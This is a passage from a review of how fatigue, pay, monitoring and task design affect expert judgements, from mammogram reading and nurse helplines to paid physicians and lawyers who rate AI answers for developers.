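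The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference would mean 28,400 fewer recalls a year. The average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Cases typically took about half a minute, so most experts would need around two hours to read 200.

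The data came from a trial designed to counter fatigue. In half of the trial, the two experts assigned to each batch read it in opposite orders. Recalls and reading times fell for both as they worked, so easier cases at the end of a batch can't explain the trend. The trend also appeared when the team compared only sessions of similar minimum length, so fast, lenient readers working longer can't explain it either.

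Norwegian records seem less reassuring. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and found that the radiologists raised fewer false alarms as a batch went on, but also found fewer cancers. Estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the 10th case to 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th.

| Cases since the last break | England: women recalled | England: cancers found per 1,000 | Norway: false alarms | Norway: cancers found per 1,000 |
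|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.24% | 7.0 | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| 60 | 3.89% | 6.9 | 4.9% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 6.8 | 4.6% | 3.8 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 6.4 | 3.9% | 3.6 |

The English and Norwegian results are more similar than the studies' conclusions suggest. Between the 20th and 200th cases, the estimated number of cancers found fell by 8% in England and 10% in Norway. Only the Norwegian fall was statistically significant, partly because the Norwegian study had almost three times as many readings. From the start of a session to the 200th case, the English data are compatible with a change in cancers found between a 20% fall and a 3% rise. The English estimate also depends on how long a pause must be to count as a break. It becomes a small rise if the minimum is 10 minutes, and a fall of 2 to 4% if the minimum is an hour or more.

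The Norwegian figures also have weaknesses. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist caught it, so they left out cancers that both missed. They also found an implausibly high rate of cancers in the first three cases of a batch, probably because colleagues had flagged suspicious images for urgent reading. They excluded those three cases from the main analysis, but any flagged cases that came slightly later would still make performance early in the batch look better than it was.

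### A stricter threshold

Signal detection theory helps to explain how readers can become both quicker and more specific. In this theory, each case looks more or less suspicious to the reader. Cancers look more suspicious than healthy tissue on average, but the two overlap, because some healthy tissue looks alarming and some cancers barely show. The reader recalls every woman whose image looks more suspicious than a personal threshold. Performance can change because readers get better or worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, or because they move the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed cancers, even if the reader can tell the two apart as well as before.

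At the start of their working day, the English experts correctly cleared an average of 95.3% of healthy women. Between the 91st and 200th cases, this rose to 96.5%. If a reader who caught 80% of cancers made the same change only by becoming stricter about flagging cancer, the standard version of the theory predicts that sensitivity would fall to about 76%. Even with a million women, the study can't rule out a fall of that size, because only about one in a hundred had cancer.

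Taylor Phillips and colleagues favour this explanation over a general loss of vigilance. They draw on a model by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which a searcher has one threshold for reporting something and another for giving up. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner. Taylor Phillips and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms has the same effect, which would explain both the fewer recalls and the shorter reading times. Rational inattention predicts much the same for readers whose default label is "no cancer".

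In Norway, the median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th, but Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading explained only 17% of the fall in cancers found.

A stricter recall threshold can be worthwhile. In the English estimates, readers at the 200th case recalled 142 fewer women per 10,000 than at the start and found six or seven fewer cancers. Fewer than 5% of the recalls they gave up would have found a cancer, compared with 15% of recalls at the start of the session. The screening programme must judge whether avoiding about 20 false alarms justifies one later diagnosis. But a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement either way, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer.

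### Pace and stakes

Readers in a laboratory know that no patient will suffer if they miss something. Taylor Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' performance on test sets poorly predicts their performance in the clinic, and suggest that clinicians' wish to prevent illness helps sustain their attention. Laboratory sets also contain far more disease than clinical ones. About half of Krupinski's cases were abnormal, so the rarity of abnormalities is unlikely to explain why her readers reported fewer as they went on.

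High stakes can't be the whole explanation, because wartime radar operators were looking for real submarines and aircraft and their detection still dropped after 30 to 45 minutes, though the surviving report gives few details of the method. Control over the pace may matter more. A mammogram, unlike a radar signal, stays on the screen until the reader decides. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing, detection declined over time only when the flow of bags was heavy. In the CT experiment, a day's work did not change readers' search time on ten extra sequences that they could scroll through freely, and Krupinski and colleagues suggest that active control of the display might reduce the effects of fatigue.

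Specialists who rate AI answers combine features of both settings, because they can often set their own pace but have no patient waiting for the result.

### Later in the day

The mammogram sessions lasted a couple of hours, but over a whole day, recalls sometimes rise instead of falling. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of almost 100,000 breast screening exams in Rhode Island. When radiologists with five years' experience or less read digital breast tomosynthesis, a technique that produces hundreds of images per exam, the odds of recall rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day. Over eight hours, that would more than double the odds. More experienced radiologists showed no increase, and neither group did when reading ordinary digital mammograms.

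A less experienced reader who is tired may recall the patient in a doubtful case to be safe, while a reader deep into a run of normal cases may judge it normal. If both happen, a developer can't assume that tired raters will become more lenient or more strict. The study compared hours of the day and did not measure fatigue, so other differences between morning and afternoon could also contribute.

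Errors become more common on very long shifts and at night. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that when ten residents worked more than ten hours, senior colleagues found major discrepancies in 2% of their reports from the last two hours and 1% of their earlier ones. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) describes a study in which even fully qualified radiologists made more mistakes on body CT scans in the evening and at night.

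Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, found the opposite at a Shanghai hospital, in 8,338 emergency reports that junior radiologists wrote and seniors reviewed. The seniors corrected 28.9% of reports from the first part of the day shift and 22.2% from the second. On night shifts the rate fell from 22.9% to 19.0%. The workload also fell, from about 30 reports an hour to 10 on the night shift, so the juniors had more time for each report. The seniors were working shifts too, and may have missed more mistakes as they tired, which would also lower the correction rate. A developer who uses one specialist to check another's labels would have the same difficulty telling better labels from a tired checker.

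### Nurses on telephone helplines

Nurses who assess callers resemble AI raters more than radiologists do, because the nurses judge words. A journal accepted Andersson and colleagues' plan to study the Swedish advice line before they obtained the data. The plan covered their two predictions from rational inattention theory, that tired nurses would give more default ratings and would rate calls as more urgent.

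Their best test compared nurses on two shifts during the hours when the shifts overlapped. Between 1 and 5 p.m., nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken four. Calls went to whichever nurse was available, so both groups received the same mix. The team also compared busy runs of calls immediately before and after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes.

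All four tests favoured no effect, with Bayes factors above 22, meaning that the data on each test were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as they were under the fatigue hypothesis. However, a Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows for. In the overlap tests, the team's fatigue hypothesis allowed for shifts of ten points or more on a five-point urgency scale, a range so wide that almost any realistic result would count against it.

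The morning nurses gave slightly higher urgency ratings, by 0.05 standard deviations. If the hypothesis had instead predicted effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the team designed the study to detect, the same result would have given a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly any evidence.

The 95% interval for the effect on urgency runs from about zero to 0.10 standard deviations, and its upper end is half the effect the team was looking for. For default ratings, the interval allows an increase from about 50% of calls to at most 55%. A strong effect after 6.5 hours of work is therefore very unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

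The study has other limits. Andersson and colleagues inferred fatigue from hours worked and breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been spent on paperwork. The nurses also used software that guided them through each symptom, which may have helped them avoid mistakes when tired. Most importantly for AI feedback, the team could not tell whether each rating was right. If tired nurses had rated more calls too high and more too low, the average urgency could have stayed the same.

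By contrast, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) found that nurses on a Scottish helpline were more likely to refer patients to another health professional the same day as they took more calls without a break. The study covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses. The odds of such a referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break, and by 49% in total between the end of one break and the start of the next. Total time on shift had no significant effect.

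If fatigue builds up only between breaks, the Swedish comparison of overlapping shifts would miss it, because nurses on both shifts took breaks. The fair comparison for the Scottish result is the Swedish test before and after breaks, which covered 4,940 calls to 77 nurses. In that test, urgency was slightly lower before a break than after it, the reverse of the Scottish pattern. This makes a general law of decision fatigue less credible, but it doesn't refute the Scottish result, since the two services used different outcomes and rules.

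### Doctors, judges and the order of cases

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies and reports. Of the tests of decision fatigue in them, 45% showed a significant effect, compared with the 5% or so expected if fatigue had no effect and researchers had analysed their data impartially. But researchers often had many outcomes to choose from, and a team that tried ten unrelated outcomes would have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result by luck alone. The review also found that studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently, which makes it easier to count almost any trend as support.

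A well-known study by Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, perhaps because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent rise across two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors there prescribed antibiotics for 9.7% of respiratory infections at 8 a.m., 9.6% at noon, 8.3% at 1 p.m. and 8.8% at 4 p.m.

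Other decisions did change during the day. Military doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., and Gutman and colleagues attribute the fall to fatigue. But soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic early, which could explain the fall. Decision fatigue is also used to explain opposite behavior. Linder's tired doctors gave patients what they wanted, while the military doctors supposedly refused it.

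At the Swedish helpline, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. A change in the mix of callers, including people who phone when their local clinic is closed, probably explains this rise, which Andersson and colleagues warn could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

The most famous study of decision fatigue has the same weakness. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. They treated the order of cases as effectively random, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner later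 used simulations to show that scheduling could also exaggerate the effect in another way. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick refusals.

These criticisms don't prove that fatigue had no effect on the judges. Andersson and colleagues mention an unpublished follow-up that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with mixed results. But a drop from 65% to almost zero is far larger than anything in the radiology experiments, where researchers knew the right answers and controlled the cases. Because the parole cases weren't heard in random order, the records can't show how much of that drop came from fatigue.

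### Breaks and session limits

Rules on breaks are stricter than the evidence supports. British guidance for cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30 minutes. According to European guidelines from 2006, mammogram readers perform worse after 30 to 40 minutes, but Backmann and colleagues describe this claim as mainly expert opinion.

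In the English mammogram records, breaks partly reset the recall rate upwards, and experts read more slowly when they returned. Experts started the working day with a recall rate of about 5%, which fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When the analysis counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2% by the 200th case. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had found a similar pattern in seven readers, who recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of at least an hour than in the next ten.

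If breaks mainly lower the threshold for flagging a case, their value depends on whether a missed problem or a false alarm is worse. In breast screening, extra recalls cause anxiety and use up clinic time, so Taylor Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. For a physician checking AI answers for dangerous advice, a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm, so a break that makes the physician more suspicious could be useful. However, the mammogram data don't clearly show that readers find more cancers after a break.

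Few experiments have tested remedies for fatigue in real workplaces. In the trial that supplied the English data, the second expert read each batch in reverse order so that the two experts would not both be tired on the same cases. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. The typical batch had only about 35 cases, which may be too few for fatigue to matter. In a four-month airport study, baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those on the usual 20-minute limit, and felt more engaged.

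In laboratory vigilance tasks, breaks often slow the decline in performance, though not in every experiment. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found no robust real-world tests of break schedules, caffeine, lighting or fewer interruptions for radiologists. Krupinski passes on, as common sense, the usual advice to look at something 20 feet away for 20 seconds every 20 minutes. This advice is meant to reduce eye strain and, by her account, has not been shown to affect accuracy.

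The best session length probably depends on the task. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 breast MRI scans in one batch, and cites a suggested batch size of 60 to 70 for mammograms. Each MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram, so readers may tire after fewer cases. Similarly, a session limit that suits short chatbot answers could be too high for long medical histories.

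The English experts could also stop when they felt tired, so their long sessions may be the ones in which they felt alert enough to continue. Experts who chose to read 200 mammograms in a row did so without a clear loss of sensitivity, but we can't infer from the records how those who stopped sooner would have performed if a manager or a quota had made them continue.

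## Paid annotation as it is done: session logs, pay and raters' accounts

The mammogram experts could stop when they felt tired, but people who label text for pay often work to a deadline or a target time. Labelling software can record the time of every label, so a project's logs can show how its raters' work changed over an afternoon or a semester. One of the most detailed published logs comes from students who labelled tweets.

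### Three students and 3,565 tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues paid three undergraduates by the hour to judge the mood of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. They trained on 65 tweets, then worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May, each on their own schedule.

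Agreement between the students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. In this version of kappa, every label is equally likely by chance, so its values are higher here than Cohen's kappa would be. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this "autopilot", meaning that the students had begun repeating a default label without thinking.

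The longer runs are weaker evidence of autopilot than they appear, because careful raters also repeat a label when similar tweets appear in a row. About 43% of the tweets in the finished data set are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. Careful labelling of that mix in random order would give runs averaging 1.6. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give runs averaging 1.85, so the later runs may be longer because the later tweets were more alike. The training batch is also a low baseline, since 1.5 is the shortest average run that three labels can produce in random order. A fairer test would be to shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones. Anyone can run this test with the timestamps the team released.

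Long sessions probably didn't cause the decline either. At nine seconds a tweet, 500 tweets take 75 minutes, and the students spread the last batch over a month. The steepest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in the fifth batch, when the university's tests and assignment deadlines were concentrated. The students may well have been tired, but more likely from studying than from labelling.

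Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that people who label a tweet at the same moment have similar energy levels and read borderline cases the same way. But three people working independently would be unlikely to reach the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times.

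The raters may have sat together and worked through the list at the same time. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk, and conferring would explain their near-perfect agreement. Energy levels also don't explain well why agreement was the same after a gap of minutes as after a gap of hours.

Without those 901 tweets, overall kappa drops from 0.76 to 0.68. If the students conferred in March and worked alone in May, that change explains much of the decline, and the later figures better show how much they agreed independently. The team recommends that raters label each batch within a shared time window. For a developer who pays three physicians to label each answer, that could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

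### Practice or carelessness

The Setswana students also got faster, but speed alone can't show whether a rater is improving or giving up. A physician may go from five minutes per answer to two by learning the rubric by heart, or by getting bored and skipping the last three paragraphs. In the Setswana logs, speed rose most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement collapsed later, when speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed about.

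Researchers need a measure of the work itself to tell practice from carelessness. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) got one in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* by having 25 raters label the same texts twice. The texts were AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. For each dialogue, raters marked which of 20 persuasion techniques appeared and described the likely intentions and consequences in their own words. Ten raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in a week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

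On the second pass, the average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9. Agreement (alpha) among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, which is too small a change to mean much, while agreement among the other raters stayed at about 0.29. The experts also listed 3.3 consequences per dialogue, up from 2.3. Raters who were saving effort would have written less, so practice explains the experts' speed better than carelessness does.

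Two features of the study make the raters look better than they otherwise would. The team held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, which may have helped the raters as much as practice did. It also excluded gaps of under a minute from the timings, though a rater who clicked through without reading would leave gaps that short.

The raters found the work harder even as they sped up. Their scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6, and they reported more effort and frustration. A developer who looked only at their labels would have seen no sign of this strain. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that learning had made the raters more aware of their own mistakes, but the raters also became more confident in their labels over the same period. Hockey's model of fatigue, in which people maintain their performance by trying harder and feel worse as a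 result, fits the results at least as well.

The experts' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.51, only slightly higher than their agreement with each other. Some of the changed labels were probably improvements. But as with the pathologists who reread their slides, much of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from individual experts' inconsistency.

### What better logs can reveal

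*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) combines random order with hidden repeats, which few annotation projects do. Two people labelled sentences from papers on language technology, partly for whether they found the phrasing annoying. One kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. The second annotator called more sentences annoying as the project went on. That rate jumped between two batches labelled on different days but was flat within each batch, so the increase didn't come from fatigue building up over a session.

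Individual logs can look much worse. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) re-examines a set of simple photographs that members of the public labelled 200 at a time. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another declined in the second half and partly recovered, but still passed eight of ten attention checks. These cases show that a gradual lapse can get past the usual checks, but not how common such lapses are, because the researchers chose these people for their drifting accuracy.

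*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference labels for shifts that working conditions cause in how a rater labels. It responds to the concern that these shifts could carry over into the reward model, especially if many raters shift in the same direction.

### Fifteen seconds on a clinical case

*CLR-voyance* (2026) is closer to specialist feedback than the Setswana and persuasion projects, neither of which had doctors or lawyers rating AI answers. Its raters compared pairs of model answers about hospital patients. Raters' median decision times were 13 to 18 seconds for spine cases and 35 to 55 seconds for obesity cases.

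At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read about 50 to 75 words in 13 to 18 seconds. The raters were not necessarily careless, because they may have already read some of the answers in an earlier pairing. They also slowed down for some cases, and one spine rater spent more than five minutes on one case in ten.

The raters' choices are more worrying. The spine raters preferred the longer answer in 98.7% of decisive verdicts. The CLR-voyance team attributes this to its own model writing fuller answers than its rivals, and completeness is a virtue in clinical advice. But a rater who had stopped reading and always picked the longer answer would have left almost the same record. The slower obesity raters followed length less closely. When they compared GPT-5 with the team's model, they chose the longer answer only 37% of the time.

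The obesity raters also agreed with one another less. A developer who judged the two groups by agreement would therefore prefer the spine raters, who were faster and almost always chose by length. The spine raters may have agreed more because their cases had clearer winners. Hidden repeats could have helped settle this, but the team re-showed only one pair in each group. Both raters reversed their choice, but two cases are far too few to estimate a reversal rate.

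### Who hires specialists, and for how much

AI developers recruit many of their specialists through brokers. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which hire bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI labs. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), investors value Mercor, founded in 2023, at $10 billion.

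Mercor was paying professionals over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour, so most of them are probably working part-time or waiting for tasks.

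Rating answers is only one of the jobs on offer. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, excerpted by Longreads. Some wrote rubrics, a single one of which could take several hours. Others graded chatbot answers against those rubrics, wrote the ideal answer, or invented "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. Teams of lawyers or consultants played the staff of an imaginary company and produced a hundred or more documents for models to work with. The science writer John Horgan quotes a recruiting email with a similar list of duties in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026).

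Pay varies widely, even within a profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week, though this is a single example.

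Ordinary listings pay much less than the headlines suggest. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives each platform's median advertised rate in early December 2026, based on the brokers' public job boards. The medians ranged from $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. These are not actual earnings, and they vary partly because platforms recruit in different countries. Still, all the law medians are far below the $550 an hour at which the ACORD team valued its volunteer attorneys' time. Lawyers with full practices have little financial reason to take most of this work, so the people who accept it may not be typical of their profession.

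### Deadlines and monitoring

Dzieza's interviewees describe work that stops and starts without warning. A former freelance journalist who went by Katya had been writing rubrics for Mercor for two days when the company paused the project, then cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later, and she worked until she couldn't stay awake. On that project, managers announced new tasks at short notice and workers raced to claim them before they ran out.

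Several workers said Mercor tracked their time with software called Insightful, which could mark minutes as unproductive and prompt them if they stopped typing. Each task had a target time, and people who exceeded it risked losing the job. A former television writer told Dzieza that he switched the tracker off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid whenever he went over the target.

Hourly pay with a target time works much like a piece rate. A task with a target of three and a half hours at $50 an hour pays $175. A rater who needs five hours but stops logging time at the target effectively earns $35 an hour, and any extra check of a drug dose past the target is unpaid.

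Target times also make the logs less reliable. If raters switch off the tracker while they read, the log shows less time than they spent, and a researcher could mistake a careful rater for a careless one. If raters leave the clock running while they rest, the log overstates their working time. Timings from projects without time pressure or per-minute pay are more reliable, but they describe different working conditions.

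These accounts are anecdotes, mostly from people who used false names because they feared retaliation, and unhappy workers have more reason to talk to a reporter. Most of the workers Dzieza describes at length came from writing, film and design. Lawyers and scientists made similar complaints, and one lawyer mentioned messages at 6 a.m., but Dzieza does not describe any doctor's experience in detail. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account that Longreads excerpted, reports that four platforms hired her for seven projects and dismissed her from all of them between February and April 2026.

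Mercor told Fowler's publisher that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. Its spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based contracts can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The interruptions are also partly outside the brokers' control, because an AI lab often buys one batch of data and tests its effect on a model before deciding whether to buy more.

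Brokers describe their quality control mainly as recruiting the right people and monitoring them. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 workers with degrees, and Surge AI points to its Supreme Court litigators. Many brokers screen applicants with AI interviewers and automated tests, and at Mercor other workers review finished tasks. The companies say they need monitoring software to count hours accurately and prevent cheating. Credentials show that a physician could judge an answer well, and tracking shows that someone was at the keyboard, but neither shows whether the physician read the whole answer.

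### Why raters do the work

Many raters need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees and full-time employees who do the work outside office hours. Others hope to protect their careers. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that many workers see training AI as their best chance of staying relevant as automation spreads.

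Some raters are uneasy about helping to automate their own profession. A video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism, that she had joked to friends, "I'm training AI to take my job someday." A documentary maker compared the work to digging his own grave. One journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likened AI to a car and people to its fuel.

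Pleasure and curiosity also motivate raters. Katya enjoyed her first project, and all five raters whom Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed said they had become better at explaining manipulation to other people. These interviews show a range of motives, but finding out how common each one is would take a survey of a representative sample of raters.

Unease doesn't necessarily produce bad labels, and none of the reporters could compare labels from reluctant and enthusiastic raters. In the theory of rational inattention, a resentful rater who badly needs the job still has a lot at stake. Because the rater wants to keep the job, the rater will put effort into whatever the employer can see. If a broker measures minutes closely and accuracy loosely, such a rater may produce quick labels that look plausible to a reviewer.

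### Raters who ask a chatbot

Brokers sell human judgment, so they forbid raters to use AI for the work, and the brokers' employees describe a constant struggle to keep it out. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, had to invent requests that would defeat a chatbot. When the company cut the target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the tracker and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and had it make the text sound more human.

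She was writing prompts, so her case doesn't show how often specialists let a chatbot choose between two medical answers. But specialists face a similar temptation, and giving in to it could do more damage. Suppose three physicians each judge correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote is wrong on about 10% of answers. If all three copy one chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, the vote is wrong on 20%, and the physicians agree on every answer.

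Most of the usual checks would miss physicians who took their ratings from the same chatbot. The physicians would agree perfectly with one another, and would probably rate hidden repeats consistently if the chatbot did. Test items with known answers would expose them only where the chatbot fails, but developers tend to choose clear cases, which chatbots tend to get right. A developer could also end up training a model on an earlier model's preferences while paying a physician's rate for them.

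### How far the clinical findings carry over

The clinical studies of fatigue apply best to doctors and lawyers who rate answers after their normal job. A physician who logs in at eight in the evening is in much the same state as the radiologists whom Krupinski and colleagues tested after a day's work. If λ rises by the same 17%, a physician who picks the better of the two cough answers 88% of the time when fresh would pick it about 85% of the time in the evening. If the physician also leans towards longer answers, as described earlier, the rate would drop from 76% to 70%.

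Rating late into the night could do more harm, as working overnight shifts did for radiologists. Several of Dzieza's interviewees described evening and weekend rushes. A developer who released tasks in the morning would avoid some of this but would lose the practising doctors who are free only at night.

The mammogram studies apply less well to rating AI answers, because the number and mix of cases differ so much. An expert needs two hours to read 200 mammograms, while a physician who spends five minutes on each comparison completes 24 in that time. Cancers are also rare in mammograms, whereas HealthBench physicians marked nearly a quarter of the answers they judged as failing. If long runs of normal cases make readers less likely to report a problem, this should affect ordinary rating less. The effect could be as strong as in mammography when physicians search thousands of short answers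 for a few dangerous ones.

Raters of longer texts can skip a paragraph without anyone noticing, whereas a nurse who stops listening has to ask the caller to repeat something. The Swedish nurses' steady ratings therefore offer limited reassurance about these raters. A detailed rubric can guide a rater much as software guided the nurses, but only if the rater checks the answer against every item.

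Raters' control over their own pace could reduce fatigue or worsen it, depending on the contract. Raters without deadlines can reread a passage or stop for the night. But where tasks run out in minutes and the next project may never come, a tired rater has good reason to keep working.

Raters also have less reason than clinicians to stay alert. They often don't know which company will use their labels, and they will never see anyone harmed by their mistakes. A physician who cares about safe AI may be motivated by that instead, at least for a while.

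Raters also get less feedback than radiologists. A radiologist who misses a cancer may learn of it from a later diagnosis. According to Dzieza, Surge AI's workers sometimes learn that the company has dropped them only when they find their task list empty, and never find out whether their labels were the reason. Without feedback, tired raters can't tell that they have become too lenient by the end of an evening.

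These differences affect some raters much more than others. A hospital doctor who rates ten answers on a quiet evening for $180 an hour can stop when tired, but a laid-off professional who has waited three weeks for tasks may keep working until two in the morning. The broker's records will count those late hours as productive.

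## Experiments that change pay, task format or interface

A developer can pay raters for accuracy, rewrite the task or have a model suggest the answer, and researchers have tested all three. Nearly all the experiments measured accuracy or agreement, and hardly any measured whether raters became less tired.

### A bonus for accuracy

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 members of the public label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible to wheelchair users or not. Some could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten of their labels, drawn at random afterwards, were correct. Every photograph had a known answer, so workers could not try harder only on the test items.

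The bonus slowed people down more than it raised their accuracy. They spent an average of 3.14 seconds on each photograph with the bonus and 2.47 without it, a difference of 27%, while accuracy was 80.1% with the bonus and 78.2% without it. Everyone labelled the same number of photographs, so the experiment can't show whether a bonus would also lead people to label more.

These workers were close to the pass mark, where a threshold bonus should motivate people most, but extra care earned them little. For someone of average accuracy, getting two more photographs right in every hundred raises the chance of passing from about 62% to 68%, which adds 17p to their expected pay. The paper describes the £4.50 both as payment for the whole job and as an hourly rate, so it is unclear how large the bonus looked to the workers.

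Better instructions helped far more. One group read only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help. Another group read detailed rules, for example that a ramp needs a handrail and that a doorstep may be up to 2 cm high. Accuracy was 74.9% with the general instruction and 85.6% with the detailed rules, which added about 15% to the time per photograph. A third group, whose shorter rules left out the handrail and the exact height, reached only 76.8%.

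However, one of the researchers had written the answer key by applying the detailed rules. Workers who had never seen the handrail rule lost a mark for accepting a gentle ramp without a handrail. So some of the improvement was agreement with the key rather than better judgment about access. This may also be why the bonus had a statistically clear effect only among people with the detailed rules, since the others could not work out the missing rules by trying harder. A developer who pays physicians for matching a reference answer will have the same problem if the rubric leaves out something the reference assumes.

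Labelling the photographs took under five minutes on average, so the experiment shows nothing about fatigue. It is also weak evidence of how specialists would respond to pay. Laux and colleagues cite several meta-analyses that consistently find money improves performance on uninteresting work but have conflicting results for interesting work. One theory is that payment can displace a person's own interest in a task. A physician may find patients' questions interesting at first and dull by the hundredth answer, so the effect of a bonus could change during an evening even for one person.

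### One sentence at a time

A long medical answer can mix right and wrong statements, and a single score doesn't show which are which. In the *CQA-Eval* study, six physicians rated 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had written to patients' questions. They judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and clear about risks. Three physicians rated each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence. In the sentence format, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. At the end, each physician re-rated six answers from the start of the study.

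| | Agreement between physicians: whole answer | Agreement between physicians: by sentence | Same rating the second time: whole answer | Same rating the second time: by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Clear about risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 47% | 67% |

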